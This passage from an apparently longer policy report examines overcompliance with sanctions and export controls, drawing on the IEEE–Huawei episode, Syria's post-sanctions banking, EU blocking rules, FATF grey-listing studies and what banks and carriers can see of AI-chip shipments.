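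The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York, publishes many of the leading journals in electronics and computing. Shortly after Huawei's listing, IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Huawei employees on editorial boards could keep their seats but could not handle papers.

The instruction leaked at the end of May and caused an outcry in China. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society. IEEE explained that Huawei employees could still be members, submit papers and speak at conferences, but could not see other people's manuscripts before publication. IEEE was apparently worried that an unpublished paper might contain controlled technology, so that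 showing it to a Huawei employee would count as an export to a listed party.

The export rules do not apply to published information, and since 2016 they have treated a manuscript as published once its author submits it to a journal's editors or reviewers intending to make it public. On 2 June 2019 IEEE lifted the restriction, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to IEEE's publishing work.

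This is an unusually clear case of overcompliance. Huawei was still on the list in June, and its engineers were as willing to review papers as they had been in May, but IEEE now had an official answer. The protests probably led IEEE to seek that answer more urgently, but they could not have changed what the law allowed.

The direct harm was small, perhaps some late reviews and a few papers sent to less suitable reviewers, and none of it would appear in trade statistics. The damage to Chinese researchers' trust in an American publisher may have lasted longer, but it is hard to measure. Unlike most organisations, IEEE was prominent enough for the government to respond within days, and its members complained loudly. When a small distributor stops answering emails from a customer in Shenzhen, nobody asks the Commerce Department whether the rules required it to stop.

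### How much of the loss is caution?

The studies' results cannot be added together to give a total, because one study counts exports, another counts business relationships and a third counts links between banks. Comparisons can show that a listing or a fine caused firms to give up business, but not whether they gave up too much, which is what a policymaker would most like to know. The answer depends on what the firms knew about the customers concerned, and customs records do not include that information.

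Suppose American suppliers drop 100 unlisted Chinese customers after a listing. If all 100 were honest, the suppliers lost 100 lawful relationships and prevented no violations. If 30 were buying for the listed company, the suppliers lost 70 lawful relationships and prevented 30 violations, which some governments would consider worthwhile. Crosignani and colleagues would have got the same estimate either way.

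The strongest evidence is of harm to people who had no part in the decision, such as exporters in towns whose banks lost their correspondent banks. The Spanish data show how much companies' own decisions mattered, but not how many of those companies feared breaking the law. Caution is one of several plausible causes of the trade lost after the 2014 sanctions.

When trade doesn't return after a government lifts its restrictions, as happened with Iran after 2016 and more recently with Syria, the loss is easier to blame on caution, although firms may also expect the restrictions to come back. A better test would repeat the pattern of the IEEE episode on a larger scale. If officials gave written assurances to some suppliers before others, in an order unrelated to how risky their customers were, researchers could see how much business resumed in the first group while the second was still waiting.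 That would be a fair measure of the business lost to legal uncertainty.

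## Can governments get firms to comply without overcomplying?

IEEE wanted to keep Huawei's engineers as reviewers and needed only an official answer about the law. But even a bank that understands the law perfectly would lose $500 a year on the small electronics trader in the earlier example, because the account brings in $2,000 and costs $2,500 in checks and risk.

A government can make the check cheaper or the penalty less likely. The effects in this table are invented to illustrate where each remedy acts.

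| Remedy | Cost of checking | Average cost of penalty | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Clearer guidance | $1,200 | $700 | +$100 |
| Comfort letter or licence | $1,500 | $200 | +$300 |
| Safe harbour for a full check | $1,500 | $0 | +$500 |
| Safe harbour for a signed form | $200 | $0 | +$1,800 |
| Approved-customer list | $200 | $200 | +$1,600 |

A government can also punish refusal. If refusing the trader cost the bank $600 on average, the bank would accept him and lose only $500.

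### Guidance, letters and licences

Smith and Poplin want OFAC to publish explanations with each new set of sanctions and to say what a listed party must do to get off the list. This would save firms legal fees and months of guessing, but it would also somewhat reduce OFAC's discretion. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, objects that such explanations are a road map for violators.

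Officials can also visit firms and encourage lawful business. Smith and Poplin think this worked for Russian food exports in 2022. After Treasury officials met banks' compliance teams, wheat exports returned to nearly normal levels, and by November food prices were at a nine-month low. But Russia also had a record wheat harvest that year, so the meetings may explain only part of the improvement.

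A comfort letter is more specific, assuring a firm that a transaction is lawful and that the authorities will not pursue the firm if something goes wrong. According to Smith and Poplin, firms ask OFAC for these letters more than for anything else, but OFAC has been reluctant to write them, although no statute forbids it. A letter from OFAC alone may not be enough for a bank that also fears state regulators and criminal prosecutors, which was HSBC's complaint about Iran.

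Licences give formal permission, either to one applicant (a specific licence) or to anyone who meets the terms (a general licence). Speed matters in an emergency. OFAC issued a general licence for relief work in Syria within three days of the February 2023 earthquake, but it had taken 15 months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic to issue licences for Covid-related work.

Licences often fail because the firm that holds one depends on other firms that gain little from it. In CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, the former trade lobbyist William Reinsch describes an exporter with many OFAC licences for humanitarian trade with Iran who increasingly could not get bank finance. The banks thought sorting permitted transactions from forbidden ones was too much work for the money. The licences dealt with the exporter's own legal risk but hardly reduced the checking the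 banks had to do.

### Safe harbours and approved customers

A safe harbour protects a firm from punishment for a violation if the firm can show that it made certain checks. US banking rules contain a narrow one. American banks may not hold accounts for foreign shell banks (banks with no physical presence anywhere), but the rules treat an American bank as compliant if it obtains a certificate from each foreign bank at least every three years. The protection ends if the American bank has reason to suspect the certificate is wrong.

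Aid groups have asked for something similar. The Norwegian Refugee Council held talks in 2022 with banks, governments and humanitarian organisations, which led to a recommendation that banks handling humanitarian transfers to high-risk areas get better legal protection.

An approved-customer list moves the work of checking customers from suppliers to the government. BIS has run one, the Validated End-User programme, since 2007. It lets suppliers send specified items to approved foreign sites without a licence for each shipment. This suits a few large buyers that officials can inspect, but a new company like Larch Compute would struggle to qualify. Approval can also end for political reasons. In August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China would lose their approved status at the end of the year.

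### Did banks respond to Resolution 2664?

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. It covers funds, goods and services necessary for the timely delivery of aid or for other activities that support basic human needs, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption*. The Council at first limited the exemption to two years for sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida, then removed that limit in December 2024.

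The resolution did not change national sanctions, so governments had to amend their own rules. OFAC issued or amended general licences across all its programmes within two weeks, and the EU began adopting the exemption in February 2023.

An earlier exemption had given reason to doubt that the new licences would work. The Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan in December 2021, when more than half the population faced acute hunger, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). But Jenkins, a reporter for an association of sanctions specialists, writes that aid agencies there were still cut off from vital funding. Smith and Poplin warned in 2023 that the new licences would matter only if they changed the calculations of banks, insurers and freight forwarders.

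The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) concludes that Resolution 2664 made it easier for aid groups to get financial and other private services, which suggests that it reduced overcompliance to some extent. Some states had feared that listed groups would get hold of the aid. The institute found no reported evidence of this, but aid groups and banks would have little reason to publicise such losses.

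The institute also thinks the resolution needs fuller implementation, and bankers seem to agree. In the Norwegian Refugee Council's *NRC recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers*, financial-sector representatives ask governments to adopt broad, matching exemptions modeled on the resolution. A bank checking a payment against UN, American, European and British rules saves little work if only some of them contain a simple exemption. This evidence doesn't show how many banks changed their policies, and a charity's account may remain unprofitable even when it is plainly legal.

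### Syria after sanctions relief

Syria is a larger test, because the United States removed most of the legal barriers and officials repeatedly told banks that they could return. On 13 May 2025, five months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, President Trump announced that he would lift sanctions. On 23 May, according to Davis Polk, OFAC issued General License 25, which authorised a broad range of business, and FinCEN allowed American banks to hold accounts for the Commercial Bank of Syria. The State Department also issued a 180-day waiver of the mandatory sanctions under the Caesar Act, a law that threatened foreign firms doing business with the Syrian government.

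OFAC's *Promoting Accountability for Assad and Regional Stabilization Sanctions* gives the later dates. OFAC took all Syrian financial institutions off the SDN List on 30 June 2025, and the Syrian sanctions programme ended the next day. OFAC said explicitly that American banks could open correspondent accounts for Syrian banks. Congress's repeal of the Caesar Act became law on 18 December 2025. On 24 August 2026 the United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

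The first bank transfer came quickly, in mid-June, with a payment from a Syrian bank to an Italian one (Reuters, *Syria makes first international bank transfer via SWIFT since war*, 2025). The governor of Syria's central bank expected transactions with American banks within weeks, and he told The National (2025) that Syrian banks would generally have correspondent banks within the same period.

He was much too optimistic. In February 2026, The National's *Legacy socialism, vested interests, banks that say no* (2026) reported that Syrian banks were still struggling to open accounts in Europe and the United States, and ties had begun to resume only in the previous few weeks. In April, traders said in Daily Sabah's *Syria, Türkiye near correspondent bank account deal, mull currency swap* (2026) that business with neighbouring Turkey still relied on cash and money-transfer offices.

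In October 2026 JPMorgan confirmed Syria's first letter of credit in more than a decade, for diesel from the Saudi state oil company, Aramco. Reuters' *La banque américaine J.P. Morgan facilite la conclusion d'un accord syrien* quotes a Syrian oil official as saying that the bank had guaranteed the letter's execution. In late November, *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat, 2026) still described Western banks as shy. Qatar's QNB, which had kept its Syrian licence throughout the war, and Jordan's Arab Bank were more active.

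Overcompliance does not explain all of this delay, because some restrictions outlasted the announcements. In *Syria*, Duarte-Peña (2026), a UN sanctions officer writing in a personal capacity, counted the terrorism-sponsor label among the restrictions that left Western banks little freedom to act. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that Syria's new president had led, also stayed on the SDN List until August 2026. Until then, some dealings with the government depended on General License 25, which OFAC could have revoked.

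Sanctions relief even made some checks harder. Under a broad ban, a bank could refuse Syrian business without studying it. When the programme ended, OFAC relisted 139 people and organisations under other powers, so a bank had to check that none of them was behind a Syrian customer. FinCEN also asked banks to scrutinise certain transactions more closely, according to Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2025).

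Foreign banks also had good reason to be cautious about Syrian banks. Syria in Transition's *Syria’s anti-money laundering dilemma*, published in November 2026, reports that compliance departments at many Syrian banks compare names with sanctions lists by hand in Excel. The FATF has kept Syria on its grey list of countries with weak controls against money laundering since 2010, and may keep it there into the 2030s. Even with better relations between Washington and Damascus, a correspondent bank that relied on such screening would be taking a considerable risk.

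JPMorgan's deal came about seven weeks after the terrorism-sponsor label was removed. The timing alone doesn't show that the label had been the main obstacle, because Syria's central bank had also regained its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by March. Under the refusal rule, we would also expect banks to accept this kind of deal before they handle a Damascus shopkeeper's payment to a supplier in Milan, because the deal has a well-known seller and a shipment large enough to spread the cost of checking over, and the shopkeeper's payment has neither.

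### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

Some governments try to stop overcompliance with other countries' sanctions by making compliance itself illegal. The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European firms to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. It does not cover the Entity List.

The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*. In November 2018, soon after the United States put Bank Melli back on the SDN List, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the bank's German branch. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, and in December 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's blocking statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the firm to comply with US sanctions.

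The court accepted that a firm may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence initially suggests that the firm was obeying the American sanctions, the firm must prove it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can annul the termination, unless the economic loss to the firm would be disproportionate. In weighing this, the national court should consider whether the firm asked the European Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not done.

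Suppose a German firm earns €1 million a year from an Iranian customer and €10 billion in the United States. German law caps the fine for breaking the Blocking Statute at €500,000. Dropping the customer costs the firm at most €1.5 million in the first year, leaving aside any damages. If keeping the customer carries a one in 1,000 chance of losing the American business, the expected loss is €10 million. The firm will drop the customer if it can, and it has a strong reason not to record its reason for doing so.

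European governments also tried to make trade with Iran easier by setting up INSTEX, a payment channel that avoided dollars. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Karam Shaar Advisory's *Syria in Figures* (2025) takes INSTEX as evidence that banks will not act without strong incentives.

China's rules pose a greater threat to companies with factories or customers there. Rules from 2021 let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that interfere with Chinese firms' trade with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year bars anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. Regulations issued in March 2025 gave officials more ways to act against violators, including ordering them to stop.

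A server maker with a Chinese subsidiary could therefore break American law by supplying a customer on the Entity List, or face a lawsuit in China for refusing. It can apply for an American licence, which it will probably not get, or give a commercial reason for refusing, such as a lack of stock. Such excuses protect the firm, but they hide from both governments how much business the sanctions are stopping. If the legal threat in China is serious enough, the firm may instead give up one of the two markets.

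### Penalties for refusing customers

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed the order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. Under the order, banks should not restrict customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities, and should base decisions on individual, objective and risk-based analysis. The order directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in supervision and to look for banks with unlawful policies of refusing customers. Regulators could then fine those banks.

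In October 2025 two federal banking regulators proposed a rule against the use of reputation risk. In December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. It said that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had inappropriately treated customers differently because of their lawful business, in sectors such as oil, firearms and tobacco. The findings cover conduct before the order, so they can't show whether the threat of fines has changed how banks behave.

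The order is aimed at American customers and does not change sanctions law. If a similar rule protected the electronics trader, the bank would risk a fine for refusing him and a much larger one for serving him if he turned out to be a smuggler. Some banks would accept more honest traders, but others would just make their refusals look better justified, since a compliance officer can nearly always find an individual reason to distrust a new company.

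### Does a safe harbour invite box-ticking?

The IEEE case and Resolution 2664 are the best evidence that clear answers and broad exemptions work, at least where firms or their customers want the business and the law is the main obstacle. The evidence for official visits comes mostly from the Russian grain trade. Syria's experience suggests that even lifting most sanctions works slowly and only partially when checking remains expensive. Comfort letters are popular with the firms that would receive them, but that is weaker evidence than a change in those firms' behavior. The Blocking Statute did little to keep European companies in Iran.

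Safe harbours are harder to judge from experience, but a badly designed one would encourage firms to complete the paperwork without really checking their customers. In the table, a bank that needs only a signed form earns $1,800 from an honest trader and the same from a smuggler, so it has no financial reason to ask either of them anything else. Even genuine documents may prove little, as the shell-company experiment showed.

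Governments can withdraw the safe harbour from a firm that ignores a red flag, as the shell-bank rule in effect does. This helps, but like BIS's guidance, it gives firms a reason not to look for red flags. Regulators could instead make the safe harbour depend on how well a firm's screening works. They could send firms test orders from invented front companies, much as Finland's regulator tested screening software with altered names, and withdraw the safe harbour from firms that approved too many of them.

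The protection should also be less generous when a mistake would do more harm. A bank that wrongly clears a $5,000 payment for a clinic's medicines causes only a small loss, and the clinic usually needs the money. If a distributor wrongly clears Larch's order, a blacklisted company may receive 4,000 advanced chips that may be impossible to recover. A signed form might reasonably be enough for the clinic, but the distributor should have to establish who owns Larch and where the servers will run.

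## What has the Financial Action Task Force achieved by making banks enforcers?

Most remedies for overcompliance are rules that one government makes for its own firms. An international AI agreement that relied on private firms would need many governments to impose similar duties on theirs. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an obvious precedent because it has spent more than three decades getting governments to do this with banks. Nearly every country has adopted its rules, even though FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It is much less certain how much crime those rules prevent.

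### How a recommendation reaches a bank

The G7 countries and the European Commission created FATF in 1989. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) also lists eight other countries, seven of them European, among the founders. FATF's 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but governments write them into national law. Those laws require banks to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious transactions. National regulators can fine banks that fail to do so.

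The recommendations also cover sanctions. Under Recommendation 7, which dates from 2012, countries should freeze without delay the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed for helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Since 2020 FATF has also expected countries and banks to assess how listed parties might evade these freezes. This part of the system most resembles a blacklist of technology buyers, and front companies can be used to evade both.

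Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Each country receives a list of key reforms to make within three years, according to FATF (2026). Affiliated regional bodies evaluate countries outside FATF, and the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

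FATF may place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to an action plan and are working with FATF to complete it. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries in June 2026, including Vietnam, Kuwait and Monaco. FATF removed Monaco and three others on 30 October and added none, which left 18.

The black list is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. These include refusing to let the two countries' banks open branches and banning new correspondent accounts for them, according to an Indonesian news summary, Head Topics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026). For Myanmar, FATF asks only for stricter checks, but it will consider countermeasures if the country has not made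 further progress by February 2027.

Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to get off FATF's grey list. FATF listed it in October 2024 because of weaknesses in how it detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan, then strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information about who owns companies, and increased money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete, and assessors visited to check that the reforms were in place. FATF removed the country in October 2026, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports.

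### How a warning becomes a cost

Grey-listing a country does not oblige banks to do anything in particular. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reminds American banks that a listing does not in itself require enhanced checks on every customer connected with the country. But national regulators still encourage firms to consider the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (June 2026) acknowledges that FATF is not calling for enhanced checks, and in the same sentence encourages firms to include the list in their risk assessments.

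In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors use FATF's lists as a guide to risk and move money away from listed countries, whose governments then pass the laws FATF wants. She calls this process market enforcement.

Suppose FATF puts a small country on the grey list. A bank in Frankfurt raises the country's risk score, so payments from there take longer and local banks have to answer more questions. An investment fund chooses a neighbouring country instead. Local bankers complain to the finance minister, who now has a good reason to push an anti-money-laundering bill through parliament. The Frankfurt bank and the fund only wanted to avoid risk and paperwork, and may not know that the bill exists.

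Economists disagree about how much grey-listing affects capital flows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), provides the best-known estimate, which is that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 42 of which FATF had listed at some point. Capital flows also depend on many other factors, such as American interest rates and a country's own growth, so they used a statistical technique called lasso to choose which to control for.

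The paper measures the 7.6 percent fall in inflows against quarterly GDP. A country that produces $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion a quarter, would therefore receive $760 million less in a quarter. If the fall lasted one quarter, it would equal only 1.9 percent of annual GDP. Inflows also tended to recover after the initial drop, perhaps because investors overreact at first. The 7.6 percent estimate deserves some caution, because the paper's separate estimates for direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows are 3.0, 2.9 and 3.6 percent, which add up to 9.5 percent.

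A more basic problem is that FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and a badly supervised banking system may put investors off even without a listing. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) therefore warns that a correlation between listing and economic changes doesn't prove that listing caused them.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself. One of their methods compares flows just before and just after FATF publishes its decision, when the country's underlying problems should be much the same. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percent of quarterly GDP. Their broader estimates range from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. When FATF took countries off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back, possibly because banks take longer to rebuild correspondent relationships than to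 cut them. These estimates are well below the IMF paper's, but by design they exclude money that moved earlier, during the evaluation.

Other researchers doubt that listing has a general effect. In a 2019 article, Morse estimated that grey-listing reduced inflows to banks by about 15 or 16 percent, but only ten of the 39 countries in her sample had been on the list. When Case-Ruchala and Nance added the other countries that FATF listed in those years, in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2024), the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

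In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared each country on an earlier FATF blacklist with a weighted mix of unlisted countries. GDP per person fell significantly in some of the listed countries. Payment records also suggest a modest effect. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of the SWIFT network by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which found that the rest of the world sent 7 to 10 percent fewer payments to a country after it was added to the grey list.

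The United Arab Emirates seems to have lost little from being on the grey list, which it left in February 2024. According to fDi Intelligence, its appeal to foreign investors was largely unharmed. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest losses in open economies, and the UAE is very open to trade. It seems to have lost little despite this, so a country's wealth and importance as a financial centre may protect it.

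The evidence suggests that grey-listing probably reduces inflows to many poorer countries, at least for a while, but it doesn't support a single estimate of what a listing costs. Morse's argument may hold without one, because a finance minister who has read that the loss could reach 7.6 percent of GDP has a reason to act even if the true figure is 1 percent.

### Do banks look harder at risky customers?

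FATF wants banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more thoroughly. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether banks do this. They had earlier posed as fictitious customers to see how easily they could set up anonymous companies. This time they formed a dozen real companies and trusts and asked banks to open accounts for them.

| Where they registered the company or trust | What a bank should infer |
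|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand | Low risk, used as the baseline |
| United Kingdom | A leading financial centre |
| United States (Delaware and California) | A powerful country that polices foreign accounts |
| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | Possible tax evasion |
| Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh | Possible corruption |
| Pakistan | Possible terrorist financing |

*Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks. They wrote to each bank three times, at least three months apart, on behalf of a supposed consultancy. To vary the reward, they chose at random whether to say that the company had recently done more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million of business. Half of the emails included one or more extra messages, such as a mention of penalties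 for breaking the rules or an insistence that the owner wanted secrecy. The researchers recorded whether the bank replied, whether it was willing to open an account, and whether it asked for proof of the owner's identity.

According to the draft, banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. Caution probably explains little of the silence, because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent beforehand.

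Findley, Nielson and Sharman call banks "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward" in the abstract of *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, and describe the effects as small. They are blunter in their summary of the published article, where they say the rules don't work. Banks made little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk companies when deciding whether to reply, offer an account or identify the owner. The researchers think habit may be the reason, since staff at a large bank follow a standard procedure for new companies whether the email comes from Auckland or Dhaka.

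This result fits poorly with the refusal rule, in which banks weigh a customer's profit against the cost of checks and penalties. If banks did so from the first email, a company with $30 million of business should have received more favorable replies than one with $500,000. But a stranger's emailed claim about turnover is weak evidence, and a bank might do the calculation only when its compliance department reviews the full application. The experiment mainly measured the stage before that review.

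The draft also reports that more banks refused or failed to reply when an email came from a Pakistani company or demanded secrecy, but those that offered an account were not noticeably stricter about identity. The banks seem to have made a yes-or-no choice, which is closer to de-risking than to the graduated checks FATF recommends. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that these had to be the owner's, so a smuggler could have sent an employee's passport.

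### Money recovered and money spent

Firms spend $200 billion to $400 billion a year directly on complying with money-laundering rules, according to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025). The same paper cites estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate 0.1 to 1.1 percent of illicit funds.

Nobody knows how much money criminals make. If the total were $3 trillion a year, the authorities would recover $3 billion to $33 billion, and firms would spend six to 133 times the amount recovered on compliance.

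The best-known attack on this record is a 2020 article by Ronald Pol, who asked whether anti-money-laundering policy was the world's least effective policy experiment. He put its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent, and compliance costs at more than a hundred times the sums recovered. That ratio is near the pessimistic end of the range above. With the highest recovery rate and the lowest cost estimate, the system still looks expensive, but the ratio is much less extreme.

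One reply to Pol is that confiscation is a poor measure of success. If a bank turns away a drug trafficker, the authorities recover nothing, but he may have to pay someone a tenth of his income to move the cash another way, which makes trafficking less profitable. Bank records can also help convict him of the original crime. The sum recovered hardly matters for weapons programmes, since blocking a $50,000 payment for a rare component could be worth more than seizing millions from a fraudster.

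These reasonable objections show that Pol's ratio cannot settle the matter. But they describe benefits the system might have, and nobody has reliably measured how much laundering banks deter. After more than 30 years and spending on this scale, it seems fair to expect the system's supporters to produce that evidence. Nershi also found, discouragingly, that financial institutions did not suffer financial losses after news that they were involved in a laundering investigation, so investors do not seem to add much to any penalty the regulator imposes.

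FATF has done better at changing laws. Morse's 2019 article credits its list with getting many countries to criminalize terrorist financing, and the countries that left the grey list in October 2026 had all carried out reforms to get off it. But a country can pass a law without enforcing it. At the October meeting, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their own results show financial pressure on countries, not a reduction in money laundering.

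Rich countries have had the same trouble. Findley and colleagues' draft cites a 2011 British survey in which more than half of the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some of those banks explained that the customers were "very nice".

### FATF's answer to de-risking

Critics have long complained that FATF's rules lead banks to shut out poor people, charities and whole countries. In February 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach. Measures should now be "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it, and countries should encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, as well as allow them. FATF also published new guidance on financial inclusion that year.

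In June 2026 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) wrote the UN's humanitarian exemption into Recommendation 6, on terrorism sanctions, which should make it harder for a government to leave the exemption out of national law. In October it agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that those countries can put the most useful reforms first, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports.

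Simpler checks could make small customers such as the electronics trader worth keeping. But a bank must also believe its regulator will accept those checks if one of these customers later turns out to be a smuggler. FATF's text cannot guarantee that, and banks may doubt assurances from a regulator that has just fined another bank for weak controls.

Evaluators could put some pressure on regulators by marking countries down when their banks refuse low-risk customers. It will take years to find out whether they do, because the FATF adopted the first two reports of the new round only in October 2025 (FATF 2025). The grey list still gives banks a reason to be wary of entire countries, even though Recommendation 1 calls for measures proportionate to risk.

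### Why governments went along

FATF's founders were few enough to agree on rules, and their banks handled much of the world's cross-border money. Other governments had no vote on the first recommendations, but ignoring FATF was risky because their banks needed dollar accounts in New York and correspondent banks in other financial centres. Regional bodies later let these governments help evaluate one another. The evaluations showed which countries were behind in applying the recommendations, and the lists gave those countries consequences that a finance minister could see.

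This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since there is only one FATF. Fear of terrorism after September 2001 must have helped too, as did the huge fines that American authorities imposed on foreign banks.

It also implies that the pressure is weakest on governments that do not depend on foreign banks or have already lost access to them. North Korea is still on the black list, and FATF still regards it as a serious proliferation threat. The United States is at the other extreme. It no longer requires its own companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. FATF adopted its latest evaluation of the country in October 2026 and will publish it in December. Even if the report is harsh, few foreign banks could realistically treat the United States as a risky country and close their dollar accounts.

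## What can banks and carriers see of a technology shipment?

FATF designed its rules to track money, whereas export controls restrict goods. A bank usually sees only the payment for those goods, and a carrier sees a closed, labeled crate.

### A payment and a waybill

If the servers cost $300,000 each, Larch Compute's order for 500 comes to $150 million. The table compares what the banks learn from the payment with what the carrier learns from the waybill, the document that travels with the cargo. With a letter of credit, the banks check that the invoice and the shipping documents agree with one another and with the terms of the letter, but they never see the servers.

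| | Bank, wire transfer | Bank, letter of credit | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer and payee | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Price | Yes | Yes | Declared value only |
| Type of goods | Rarely | As the seller describes them | As the shipper describes them |
| Delivery address | No | On the shipping documents | Yes |
| Weight | No | On the shipping documents | Yes |
| Chip model | No | Only if the invoice gives it | Only if the shipper gives it |
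| Final user | No | Only if the documents name one | No |

Even accurate paperwork may not show whether a server needs a licence. That can depend on the performance of its chips, but the same six-digit customs code can cover a server with eight AI chips and an ordinary office server.

The bank and the carrier would know more if they compared records. Suppose a smuggler tells the carrier that the crates hold 500 ordinary servers worth $10,000 each. The declared value is $5 million, but the bank has handled a payment of $150 million for them. Anyone who saw both figures would want an explanation, but banks and carriers have no routine way of comparing them.

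### BIS's advice to banks

General Prohibition Ten bans knowingly financing or servicing an illegal export, so a bank can break the export rules without exporting anything. The ban applies to foreign banks as well as American ones. Suppose Larch's bank lends it money for the servers in January and learns in March that they have gone to a company on the Entity List. The January loan was lawful if the bank had no reason to suspect this. A new loan in April to maintain the same servers would probably be a violation.

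BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) recommends that banks check customers against the Entity List and BIS's other lists of restricted parties, both when taking them on and regularly afterwards. It also recommends checking trade data for companies that have shipped "common high priority" goods to Russia since 2023. These goods fall under 50 customs codes that the United States and its allies prioritize for enforcement because Russia needs the goods for weapons. A bank may keep a customer that turns up in either search, but if the customer exports items covered by US export rules, the bank should ask it to certify that it has adequate controls.

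BIS does not expect banks to examine every payment before it goes through, because they know too little about the trade behind it. It recommends real-time screening only for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, and only against its most sensitive names. These include military-intelligence bodies in ten countries and certain groups of companies on the Entity List. The bank screens the names in the payment message and need not ask for more. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it establishes that the export is authorised or falls outside the rules.

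Banks are supposed to catch the other warning signs later, by reviewing past transactions. For example, a payment may have changed route at the last minute, or a customer may share an address with a listed company. If the bank can't resolve a warning sign, BIS advises it to refuse further transactions with the parties involved.

This timing would suit Larch's owners. Neither Larch nor the distributor is on a list, so the $150 million payment would pass the real-time screen. A review a month later might find that the buyer was a year old and would not name its customers. The bank could then refuse the next order, but the first 4,000 chips would already be gone.

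After a bank reports a suspicious transaction to the Treasury, BIS may send the bank further information, enough that the bank legally counts as knowing of a violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing the trade and, if appropriate, to close the account. This is more useful than another name check because it combines a payment record with what investigators know about the goods, but it works only if the bank first noticed something worth reporting.

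The guidance is formally advice, but Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* describes it as implying a significant expansion of banks' duties without any new regulation. MassPoint, another law firm, reports in *BIS Guidance* that some banks have begun to require export details from their customers. This gives banks more information, but most of it comes from the customer, and BIS lets a bank accept the customer's word unless the bank has reason to doubt it.

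### The threat to foreign banks

American guidance has little effect on a Chinese bank handling a payment in yuan for Chinese goods. In December 2023 President Biden went beyond guidance and signed an order allowing the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry.

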